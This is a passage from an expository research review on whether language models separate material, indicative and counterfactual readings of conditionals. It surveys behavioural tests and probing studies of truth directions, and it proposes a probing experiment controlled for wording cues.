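Follow-up tests found that small changes in wording could shrink or reverse the effect. In one set, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 34.8% of the time after "If the pet had loved vegetables" and 27.3% after "Because the pet loved vegetables". Adding "rather than meat" to both sentences reduced the gap from 7.5 points to 1.5. Adding "instead of meat" earlier in the sentence reversed it, with 28.5% after "if" and 33.8% after "because". GPT-3 responded most clearly to grammar when the second sentence changed from "people feed the pet" to "people would feed the pet", which continues the supposition. Its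 preference for "fish" then dropped from 34.8% to 14.0%.

None of these tests compares a counterfactual with an indicative conditional. "Because the pets are vegetarians" asserts that they are, while "if the pets are vegetarians" leaves it open. A model could therefore treat "if … were" and "because" differently without understanding "were", if it had learned only that "if" doesn't assert what follows it. Testing for the effect of "were" also requires the indicative version, "If the pets are vegetarians, people love them. In fact, people feed the pets with …". A model that is sensitive to the verb form should prefer "fish" least often after "because", more often after "if … are" and most often after "if … were".

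### Can a model learn causes from counterfactuals?

A reader who accepts that the pavement wouldn't have been wet if it hadn't rained will normally conclude that the rain made it wet. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model draws this kind of conclusion from sentences in its training data. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2 7B on 36,000 short passages about 100 fictional events with names like "event12". Some sentences conveyed that if one event hadn't happened, another wouldn't have either, while others conveyed that the second event would have happened anyway.

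The model then had to choose whether the first event causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. It chose the right cause 28.7% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%. For unrelated events, it had to choose whether the first caused the second, and it was right 53.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better than guessing on the unrelated events, but not on the three-way choice.

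One possible explanation is that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts that a model must later combine. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". But the same training worked better with other sentences. After fine-tuning on statements about which events happened in different places, the model answered correctly 84.5% of the time that the events had no causal link (chance was 33.3%). After fine-tuning on statements about which events came first, it answered correctly 76.9% of the time that the later event didn't cause the earlier one (chance was 50%).

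The second of these successes may be less impressive than it seems. Models trained on the order of events also tended to infer that the earlier event caused the later one, which doesn't follow. A model with that tendency would answer correctly that the later event didn't cause the earlier one, without understanding why.

The near-chance scores therefore suggest that Llama 2 didn't connect counterfactuals it had learned in training with causes. It might still make the connection if the same sentences were in its prompt, which Joshi and colleagues chose not to test. They also didn't train a model on the matching indicatives, which would have made the result more relevant to the difference in form. "If the barometer didn't fall, there was no storm" can be a sound inference from evidence, but "if the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm" is false, since barometers don't cause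 storms. A model that separates the readings should learn causes from counterfactuals but not from indicatives.

### Newer tests change the premise, not the verb

In recent research on language models, "counterfactual reasoning" usually means following a changed premise. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) brings together 11 datasets of text, images, symbols and code. The counterfactuals include "what if" questions, arithmetic in a different number base and new rules for a program. In one dataset, the counterfactual is a sentence with a different syntactic structure, which needn't involve a supposition.

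Yang and colleagues divide the task into four stages: identify the variables, draw a graph of what causes what, find the variable that the question changes, and predict the outcome. This resembles Pearl's procedure and helps locate errors. At the first stage, GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 at identifying the variable to be changed in a set of short "what if" questions, but between 49.6 and 71.7 on the three sets about code. The score combines the share of correct answers that the model finds with the share of its own answers that are correct. A model can evidently fail on a counterfactual problem before it starts reasoning from the supposition, so a low overall score on such a benchmark needn't reflect how the model reads "if".

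*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a consistency test that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change in the premise, and answers a third time after a second change that undoes the first. The first and third answers should match. Lin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, on mathematics and programming problems. On grade-school mathematics, most of the models were more accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. On short Python programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

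Two matching answers are weak evidence that the model understood the change, since a model that ignored both changes would also give the same answer twice. The model also writes all three answers in a single response, so it can copy the first.

One of their illustrations shows why the choice of premise matters: "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" It isn't clear whether to keep the definition of a prime number or the fact that 6 is twice 3. On Lewis's analysis, both answers are vacuously true because the premise is impossible. The verb is also indicative, so a model's answer would show which one it kept, but not how it distinguishes "is" from "had been".

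Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, use no English in their main task. They trained small networks on sequences of number pairs in which each *y* equals a fixed multiple of *x* plus an unexplained amount *u*. The network receives several pairs, then a pointer to one of them and a new value of *x*, and must predict what *y* would have been for that pair. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the chosen pair is *x* = 3, *y* = 7. Then *u* is 1, so if *x* had been 5, *y* would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. If *u* averages zero, the forecast for a new pair with *x* = 5 would be 10.

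Given enough pairs, a network with GPT-2's architecture came close to the best possible predictions. It had learned to carry over the unexplained part of the observed case, as the first step of Pearl's procedure requires, so the architecture can support the counterfactual rule. But every training question was counterfactual, so training never required the network to choose between answering 10 and answering 11. A test of whether the network responds to a question's form would mix indicative and counterfactual questions and mark each kind with its own symbol, as English does with "is" and "had been".

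### A test with both forms

None of these model studies compares an indicative with a counterfactual about the same facts, as Adams did. His own pair would be a poor test for a model because philosophers have discussed it for more than fifty years, and the model could have learned the standard verdicts from their papers. The vase example is safer, and the experimenter can change its facts as well as the verbs.

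The table covers three situations. In the first, as before, the vase is broken and Ben probably wouldn't have broken it if Ana hadn't. In the second, the vase is broken but Ben was standing by with a hammer, so the chance that he would have broken it if Ana hadn't is 0.98 instead of 0.02. In the third, Ben has no hammer and nobody has looked at the vase. It has a 0.5 chance of being broken, and if it is, the chance that Ana did it and the chance that Ben did it are unchanged from the first situation. For each situation, the table gives the probabilities of "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" on the material and indicative readings, and of "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" on the counterfactual reading.

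| Situation | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken, Ben unlikely to step in | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Vase broken, Ben likely to step in | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Nobody has looked, Ben unlikely to step in | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Without the evidence that the vase is broken, the indicative falls from 1 to 0.05, because the vase is probably intact if Ana didn't break it. Removing that evidence hardly changes the counterfactual, but the counterfactual rises from 0.07 to 0.98 when Ben gets his hammer.

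A model that ignores the verb forms would give the same answers to both sentences in every row. A model that gives lower numbers whenever a sentence contains "had" might look right in the first row, but it would fail in the second, where both answers should be high. The third row separates the material reading from the indicative one. The disagreement about what "had" conveys doesn't change the pattern, since someone who concludes from the counterfactual that Ana did break the vase will answer 0.02, 0.98 and 0.02.

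Testing whether a model infers that the antecedent is false requires a separate question. The experimenter could leave out the facts about who broke the vase, report that a friend said one of the two sentences, and ask whether the friend thinks Ana broke it. A model might answer this question as people do and still give 1 to the counterfactual in the first row. It would then have learned that "had" suggests A is false, but not which facts to set aside.

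Tests in other languages can show how far a model depends on verb forms. German would provide pairs that differ by a single umlaut. Chinese offers a stronger test because the same conditional can mean either "if it had rained today" or "if it rains today", as Li and colleagues point out. Listeners have to work out from the context which one the speaker means.

If a Chinese sentence about the vase is ambiguous in the same way, the experimenter could put it in two conversations with the same facts. In one, a detective is working out who broke the vase. In the other, Ana's mother complains that it would still be on the shelf if not for Ana, and someone replies with the sentence about Ben. The answer should be close to 1 in the first conversation and 0.07 in the second. A model that gave these answers would be switching readings without relying on "had" or "would". If it separated the readings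 in English but not in Chinese, it might depend on the English verb forms, or it might just be worse at Chinese. Unambiguous questions about the same two conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

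## What have probes found inside models that bears on conditionals?

A model might answer 1 to "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" and 0.07 to "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" because it applies a different rule to each kind of conditional, or because it learned to give lower numbers after "had". Its activations may help us decide between these explanations. The studies below show how to tell from activations whether a model treats a statement as true, and how well this works when the statement contains "not", "and" or "or", or depends on an earlier premise. None of them compares the three readings or tests a probe on sentences with "if".

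### How to find a truth direction

To build a probe that sorts true statements from false ones, researchers record a model's activations on statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this in *The Geometry of Truth* with Llama 2 models and simple claims about cities, numbers and Spanish words.

They first had to find out which activations to use, so they took a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a matching prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the claim's last word or full stop made the model more likely to label it "TRUE". These activations therefore seem to carry information about the whole statement, including whether it is true.

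Each activation is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The simplest truth direction is the arrow from the average false statement to the average true one:

θ = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements.

To classify a new statement, the probe multiplies each number in the statement's activation by the matching number in θ and adds the products. A logistic function turns the total into a value between 0 and 1, where a high value means "true".

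Logistic regression instead uses the weights that best separate the labelled examples as its direction. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation, and searches for a direction along which their values are far apart and add up to 1.

A truth probe could be detecting likely text. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, where truth and likelihood often conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect likely endings did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict, so the truth probes must also be detecting something other than likelihood.

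A probe can also be accurate without identifying anything the model uses. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by adding each probe's direction, θ, to the activations of false translations and checking whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with directions learned from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression only 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations with about equal accuracy.

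### What "not" does to the direction

Early truth probes often failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions instead of one. They approximated the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ**g** + τp**s**,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction **g** points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction **s** points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

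A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction **g** + **s**. True and false negated statements differ along **g** − **s**. The dot product of these two directions is |**g**|² − |**s**|², so if **g** and **s** are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If **s** is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones, on average.

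This fits what Marks and Tegmark observed in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In early layers, true statements about cities separate from false ones along one direction, and true negations of those statements separate from false ones along the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and eventually line up. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, **s** would dominate at first and **g** at the end.

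In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe reverses the order.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that whether probes failed on negated statements depended more on the model than on the kind of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that did barely better than chance would pass.

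A control experiment checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. All four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals when Llama 3.1 8B had its normal weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when its weights were random.

### From "or" to "if"

Marks and Tegmark included statements joined by "and" and "or" in their tests. Bürger and colleagues later reported that their general direction also worked for such statements, though they had trained it only on simple ones. Bao and colleagues found the same with Llama 3.1 8B. All their probes scored above 0.5 on both connectives but did notably worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

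These results matter for conditionals because, on the material reading, "if A, B" has the same truth value as "not-A or B". A direction that marks the truth of material conditionals should put both sentences on the same side. If a direction doesn't separate true sentences with "or" from false ones, it doesn't reflect how truth values combine, and a conditional may fall on its "true" side for some other reason. So we should check that a truth direction transfers to "or" before using it as evidence for a material reading.

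But transfer to "or" wouldn't show that the model treats "if" as material. People who judge conditionals by supposition can still judge "or" by its truth table, and a model could too.

The existing tests also leave out "or" sentences of the form "not-A or B", which matter most here. Bao and colleagues joined only affirmative statements, whereas this form joins a negated clause to an affirmative one. The polarity-sensitive direction would push those two clauses opposite ways. In one of Bürger and colleagues' examples, a city is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam, so the two parts can't both be true. But both parts of "not-A or B" are true when A is false and B is true, one of the truth-table rows where the readings of "if" differ.

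An AUROC above 0.5 is also weak evidence that the model has combined the two clauses correctly. The table shows why.

| A | B | True clauses | "A and B" | "A or B" | Material "if A, B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | true | true | true |
| true | false | 1 | false | true | false |
| false | true | 1 | false | true | true |
| false | false | 0 | false | false | true |

A probe that counts the true clauses and ignores the word joining them would get a perfect AUROC of 1 on "and" and "or" when researchers test each separately, because every true sentence has a higher count than every false sentence with the same connective. A probe that used only the truth of the second clause would score 0.83 on both if the four truth-table rows were equally common.

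Testing "and" and "or" sentences together would show whether a probe is only counting true clauses. "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" should get a higher value than "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain", even though both contain the same clauses.

A probe that only counted true clauses would also fail on material conditionals. It would score exactly 0.5, because the only false row has one true clause and the three true rows have two, one and none. But a probe that detected only whether the consequent, B, is true would again score 0.83, so a high score on "if" sentences labelled by the truth table could mean that the probe was doing just that.

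### How does a premise change the verdict?

Indicative and counterfactual conditionals ("if A, then B") both concern whether B holds on the supposition that A is true. To look for this inside a model, we need to check whether a truth probe's value for B changes when A comes before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using premises that the prompt described as correct or incorrect.

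One of their datasets concerns pictures that the model isn't given. A prompt might include the statement that it is correct to describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the statement that it is correct to say "The children are wet". The probe estimates whether the second statement, the hypothesis, is true. The other dataset uses school science questions, for which the model may already have learned the facts.

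Schouten and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. They used differences of averages, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, including a new variant of the last method. Four scores measured the probes' errors:

- E1 measures how far the hypothesis moves when random characters replace the premise.
- E2 measures how far it moves when an unrelated premise replaces the original.
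- E3 measures how far a premise marked "incorrect" moves the hypothesis in the same direction as when it was marked "correct".
- E4 measures how far the hypothesis moves when the marking changes from "correct" to "incorrect".

Each score is a multiple of the original premise's effect, so an E2 of 1 means that an unrelated premise had as large an effect as a relevant one. E3 and E4 can't both be zero. A model that follows the prompt's labels should have an E3 of zero, because a supporting premise labeled "incorrect" shouldn't make the hypothesis more likely. If the model instead ignored the label and relied on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, E4 would be zero.

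The next table gives results for the difference-of-averages probe on Llama 2 7B, at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The middle columns show the average values for hypotheses that follow from the premise.

| Dataset and training | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | No premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
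| Science, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A relevant premise clearly affects the probe's value for the hypothesis, even when the probe was trained on prompts without premises. On the science questions, marking the premise "incorrect" removes most of the effect. Strangely, in the picture results, hypotheses such as "The children are wet" score almost as high when the supporting description is marked "incorrect" as when it is marked "correct".

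The model can't see the pictures, so its own knowledge of whether the premise is true can't explain this. If a description is wrong only in a detail, such as the number of children, the hypothesis could still be likely. But the model or the probe may also be responding to what the premise mentions, whether or not the prompt presents it as true.

The high values of E1 and E2 give the second explanation some support, because random characters and unrelated premises should have no effect. But these scores measure only the size of each change, not its direction, so they also include random fluctuation. They don't show that irrelevant text consistently made hypotheses seem more likely.

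Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it rely more on the prompt. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo, the probe values depended much more on whether the prompt described the premise as correct than they did in the base model.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's activations for a premise marked "correct" along the truth direction towards "false", without changing the prompt. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

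A premise's position along the truth direction therefore partly determines the position of a later hypothesis. The effect is modest, perhaps because the premise's words were still in the prompt and could affect the hypothesis in other ways.

### What if the premise is only a supposition?

Supposing A is different from being told A, as the spare key example showed. Schouten and colleagues marked every premise as either correct or incorrect, so their experiment can't show whether a model distinguishes supposing A from being told A.

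The intervention suggests one way a model could suppose something. It could shift its representation of A towards "true" while it processes B, much as it might for an asserted premise, and then shift it back. The comma after the if-clause would be a natural place to look for this shift, since activations over punctuation can carry information about the preceding clause. The model could also represent the supposition elsewhere without shifting A, so failing to find a shift wouldn't rule out supposition.

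A simple extension would add "Suppose that the following description is correct" to the prompts about pictures. "The children are wet" should then score about as high as it does after an asserted premise. The prompt could next end the supposition and ask about the picture itself. If the score falls back to its level without a premise, the model has kept the supposition separate from what the prompt asserts. If the score stays high, the model may have treated the supposition as an assertion, or the premise's words alone may have raised the score. Adding an unrelated supposition would help separate the two explanations.

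Success here would be evidence that the model doesn't judge "if A, B" only from the actual truth values of A and B. It wouldn't show that the model distinguishes indicatives from counterfactuals, because both involve supposing A. In the vase case, they differ in whether the model continues to treat "the vase is broken" as true, so a probe for that statement would be more informative than one for A or B.

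### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Counterfactuals are often about things that could have happened but didn't. A model that handles them well might therefore need to represent possibility as well as truth. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations using groups of closely matched events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

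For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between activations for matched sentences. They then tested these directions on other datasets, some of which made word associations misleading. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as the probabilities the models gave the sentences, and sometimes much better.

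The distinctions appeared in a regular order with increasing model size, layer depth and training. Models separated nonsense from everything else first and improbable events from impossible ones last.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. Here are some of their results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
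|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions therefore capture graded information about plausibility that isn't reflected in the probability of the text. But the plausibility of an event is different from the truth of a conditional about it. "Ana didn't break the vase" describes a possible event even if she did break it. The antecedents of the indicative and the counterfactual in the vase case both describe this event, so its plausibility can't explain why the two conditionals get different verdicts.

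Under Lewis's rule, a counterfactual is vacuous only if its antecedent is true in no possible world. Chilling a drink with fire violates the laws of our world, but it might be possible in a world with different laws. A probe that classifies an antecedent as "impossible" therefore doesn't show that the counterfactual is vacuous.

The directions could still be useful as a check. If "had" shifts the activations for an antecedent, the model may be representing the event as less plausible or as contrary to fact. Measuring plausibility separately would help distinguish the two.

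### Where would "void" be?

On De Finetti's account, a conditional with a false antecedent is void, meaning neither true nor false. Void conditionals are comparable to the plural sentences in *Neither True nor False*, such as "the patients improved" when only three of five did. That sentence and its negation are both arguably neither true nor false. Lepori and colleagues' nonsense direction doesn't help find void conditionals, because they aren't nonsense.

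The study examined only the models' answers and written reasoning, not their activations, although its subtitle uses the word "represent". With the basic prompt, the models called the positive sentence "neither" in 40% of cases and the negated one "neither" in 8%. They judged the negated sentence false 84% of the time. They were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and "not all", so they had correctly identified how many members of the group had the property.

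When the models reasoned before calling a positive sentence false, in 92% of their explanations they restated the sentence as a claim about all the members and called it false because that claim failed. The written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers, and the prompt had mentioned "all", "some" and "none".

Stating the linguistic rule in the prompt had opposite effects on different models. Yi-1.5 identified both gaps in 56% of cases, up from 1%. Llama 3.1 8B labelled both sentences false in 99% of cases, up from 54%.

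A model with this habit might call a void conditional false because it isn't true. If Ana broke the vase and the model answers "false" to "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did", it might be following something close to de Finetti's rule, even though it never says "void". A probe might distinguish void from false, but on a single direction from false to true, void sentences might lie in the middle, along with sentences whose truth the model is unsure about.

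Comparing a probe's values for "if A, B" and "if A, not-B" would help show how the model evaluates conditionals. When the prompt states that A is false, both are true as material conditionals, so a probe that tracks material truth should give both high values. If the model instead evaluates conditionals by supposing A, and the facts determine whether B follows, one value should be high and the other low. On de Finetti's account, both values should be low or both should be near the middle.

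Contrast-consistent search would be a poor choice for this comparison if researchers trained it on the same pairs of conditionals, because it favors values that add up to 1 and are far apart, which is the pattern that supposition predicts. A pair in which both conditionals are true, or both are void, would violate its training objective. A probe trained on simple facts wouldn't have this bias, though it might not transfer to conditionals.

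### How models apply a rule

Probes show what information the activations contain, but not how the model computes it. Circuit studies try to identify the parts of a model that carry out a task and how information passes between them. *A Implies B* (2024) did this for short logic problems in Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2.

In one problem, the model receives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. The model should write a short proof beginning "A is true". If the question were about E, the proof would begin with D. The researchers therefore took activations from the model's run on the problem about E, inserted them into its run on the problem about C, and measured how much each replacement shifted the model's preference from A to D.

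The parts that mattered most were attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers identified four groups of heads with different roles:

1. Some find the rule that the question is about. One head in this group put over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
2. Others move information about the rule to the place where the answer begins.
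3. A third group focuses on the relevant facts.
4. The last group picks the letter that starts the proof.

Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B had similar groups of attention heads. Gemma 2 27B also had heads that responded to the logical operator, but the researchers didn't find such heads playing a strong role in Gemma 2 9B.

This is good evidence that the models can apply a rule in steps. It doesn't favor any one reading of "if", because all three allow the inference from "A or B implies C" and "A is true" to "C is true", which takes only modus ponens and the meaning of "or". The problems also present every rule as true, so they don't test whether the model would judge a rule true when its antecedent is false. The analysis stops at the first word of the proof, so it explains how the model selects a fact but not how it judges the conclusion.

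The circuit became active mainly after the question, and did little with the rules and facts when they first appeared. A model that handles "if" sentences in this way might not evaluate a conditional until someone asks about it. A probe at the full stop ending the conditional could then find no sign of whether the model judges it true, even though the model would give an answer a few words later.

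Marks and Tegmark's probes found truth information at the end of simple factual statements with no question after them. But a model can recall where Chicago is from its training, whereas the truth of a conditional about Ana and Ben depends on facts in the prompt. Researchers should therefore record activations both at the end of the conditional and after a question such as "Is that true?", when the model has to start answering.

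## What probing experiment could separate the readings from their grammar?

A researcher could collect thousands of sentences like "Ana broke it or Ben did", "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" and "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have", and train a probe to classify them as material, indicative or counterfactual. The probe would probably be right every time, but so would a program that searched for "or", "had" and "would". Perfect accuracy would show only that the activations contain information about the words.

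Patterns that look abstract can depend on particular words. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a pattern in a model's activations whose label mentions "hypothetical or conditional situations". It was strongest at "have" after "would", and weaker for "would be" and "could have". Amplifying it made the model answer in sentences with "would" and "would have", even after a factual prompt about photosynthesis. A probe could pick out counterfactuals from this pattern alone, even if the model judged them by the same rule as indicatives.

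Carefully balancing the sentences doesn't solve the problem. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models whether actions were acceptable, either "given the social rule that …" or "considering the outcomes". Permissive and prohibitive cases were equally common in both groups. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two kinds of question with 100% accuracy, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. On 32 questions with new wording, the probe fell to 59.4% and the word classifier to 50%, a difference of three questions. A hand-written list of keywords did better than both, at 75%.

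A better experiment must use sentences whose wording is a poor predictor of their reading. No published study appears to have run such an experiment, so the design below is a proposal.

### Vary the words and the readings separately

Each reading needs several wordings, including one with words that usually go with a different reading.

| Reading | Usual wording | Other wording | Misleading wording |
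|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Ana broke it or Ben did. | At least one of these is true: Ana broke it; Ben broke it. | We would be wrong to say that neither of them had broken it. |
| Indicative | If Ana didn't break it, Ben did. | Suppose that Ana didn't in fact break it. Then Ben did. | If it turned out that Ana hadn't broken it, it would turn out that Ben had. |
| Counterfactual | If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have. | Had Ana not broken it, Ben would have. | Rerun the evening with everything else the same, but suppose that Ana leaves the vase alone. Then Ben breaks it. |

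The "Had Ana not" version follows one of the patterns in von Fintel's *Conditionals without if*, which also lists sentences like "Alex goes in that room and Billy will get very mad". "Were Ana to leave it alone, Ben would break it" is less useful because it suits a story in which nobody has touched the vase yet. The test needs a vase that is already broken, since readers hold that fact fixed when they interpret the indicative but not when they interpret the counterfactual.

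A probe that had learned to detect "or", "had" and "would" from the usual wordings would misclassify every sentence with misleading wording. The experimenter chose the labels, so people should judge the sentences first to check that the labels match their readings.

The reading can also change while the sentence stays the same. "If Ana had the key, she could open the cabinet" might come from a detective working out what Ana was able to do last night, or from someone who knows she doesn't have the key now. German has more sentences like this. Wimmer and Hörnig note in *Present counterfactuals and the indicative-subjunctive divide* that some verbs have identical past tense and past subjunctive forms, so "lächelte" can mean either "smiled" or "were to smile". The experimenter would put the same sentence in two contexts, and would need several versions of each context because the probe could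 otherwise learn to recognise the context's words rather than the reading.

Adding a sentence may also change the reading. Carter (2023), in *Conditional Collapse*, argues that indicatives and counterfactuals are equivalent wherever both are appropriate. On this theory, "had" usually suggests that the speaker has ruled out A, and listeners judge the conditional as if A had been ruled out. Adding "Maybe Ana didn't break it" removes that suggestion. If Carter is right, the counterfactual about Ben should then get the indicative's verdict of 1, although no verb has changed. But Carter calls the data subtle, and people can find a counterfactual probable while insisting that A might be true. This contrast is worth including as an exploratory test, but the main result shouldn't depend on it.

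Context can also help people accept backtracking counterfactuals, which they usually judge false. These conditionals go from a change back to what must have led to it. *Layering modalities* (2014) cites David Lewis's remark that the acceptable ones often have an unusual form, such as "would have to have". An experimenter who uses context to change the reading should avoid that phrase, because it would be another cue for the probe.

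Counterfactuals with true antecedents can serve as a control. If the story says that Ben certainly broke the vase and Ana certainly didn't, all three rules give "Ben did" a 1 and "it is intact" a 0. The sentences still differ in grammar, so a probe that separates them in this story is detecting the grammar rather than the verdict.

The other stories should leave it open whether Ana broke the vase. Wimmer and Hörnig wrote 36 short stories in which a speaker either didn't know whether A was true or believed it was false, and 66 German speakers rated conditionals in them from 1 to 7. The indicative's rating fell by 2.79 points when the speaker believed A was false, while the subjunctive's fell by only 0.54 when the speaker didn't know. A story that rules out A would make the indicative sound odd, and a probe could detect that oddness.

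### Read the activations at the same word

The activations for "had" and "didn't" differ in any model, so every prompt should end with the same question, such as "How probable is the last statement, from 0 to 100?" The probe should use the activations at the question mark.

This removes only the most direct difference between the prompts. The model can carry information about "had" forward to the question mark, and the questions in Shi's main dataset also shared an ending. The counterfactual is also one word longer than the indicative, so its question mark comes at least one token later. Adding a neutral word to the indicative's story would keep the probe from using position.

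Near the model's last layer, the activations at the question mark may contain little more than the answer the model is about to write, so the probe is more informative in earlier layers. There it could show, for example, that a model first computes the indicative verdict for every "if" and later corrects it for counterfactuals.

### Train on some wordings and test on others

Transfer to new wording is a stricter test than accuracy on familiar wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) showed this by comparing Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with classifiers given only fragments of the text. On statements comparing two numbers, the text classifiers reached accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success there is weak evidence about the model. But when Garg trained a text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the truth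 probes reached 0.97.

Probes have also often classified correctly despite misleading words in other tasks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong kind of capability. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that words associated with one kind of reasoning step usually didn't make a probe misclassify a step of another kind. These results may not hold for conditionals.

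The researcher should test transfer at every layer. Most of the sentences about Ana contain a negation, so a probe could fail on them because of the negation rather than the "if". Truth probes that fail on negated statements may do so only in some layers, and in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) they failed only in the earlier ones.

Unusual wording could also cause a failure. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes get worse as rewording makes a statement less like ordinary text, and "Rerun the evening" is a less common opening than "If Ana". The researcher should therefore measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence, and choose names and objects so that the counterfactual is the more probable sentence in half the stories. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) did something similar for probes that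 detect grammatical sentences. Making sentence probability work against the correct label lowered their accuracy by at most 3.19 percentage points.

Testing the probe in a second language would remove the English words, but might not remove the past-tense cue. *Modal interpretation of tense* points out that past tense marks counterfactuals in many languages, including Korean, Hebrew, Turkish and Basque, so a probe that transferred from English to one of these might only be detecting past tense. In Khoo's *On indicative and subjunctive*, "If Smith had entered tomorrow, he would have missed it" shows that this extra past tense needn't put the event in the past. The researcher can therefore add ordinary sentences in which it does, such as "Ana had left before Ben arrived". If the probe classifies these as counterfactual, it is detecting tense. Hungarian would be a stronger test than German,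 because it marks counterfactuals with a suffix that seems to have no other use.

### What could the probe learn by itself?

A probe with enough training data can learn to produce correct labels even if the model has computed nothing of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

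selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was almost as good at memorising arbitrary labels as at identifying parts of speech, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a reason to use linear probes here too.

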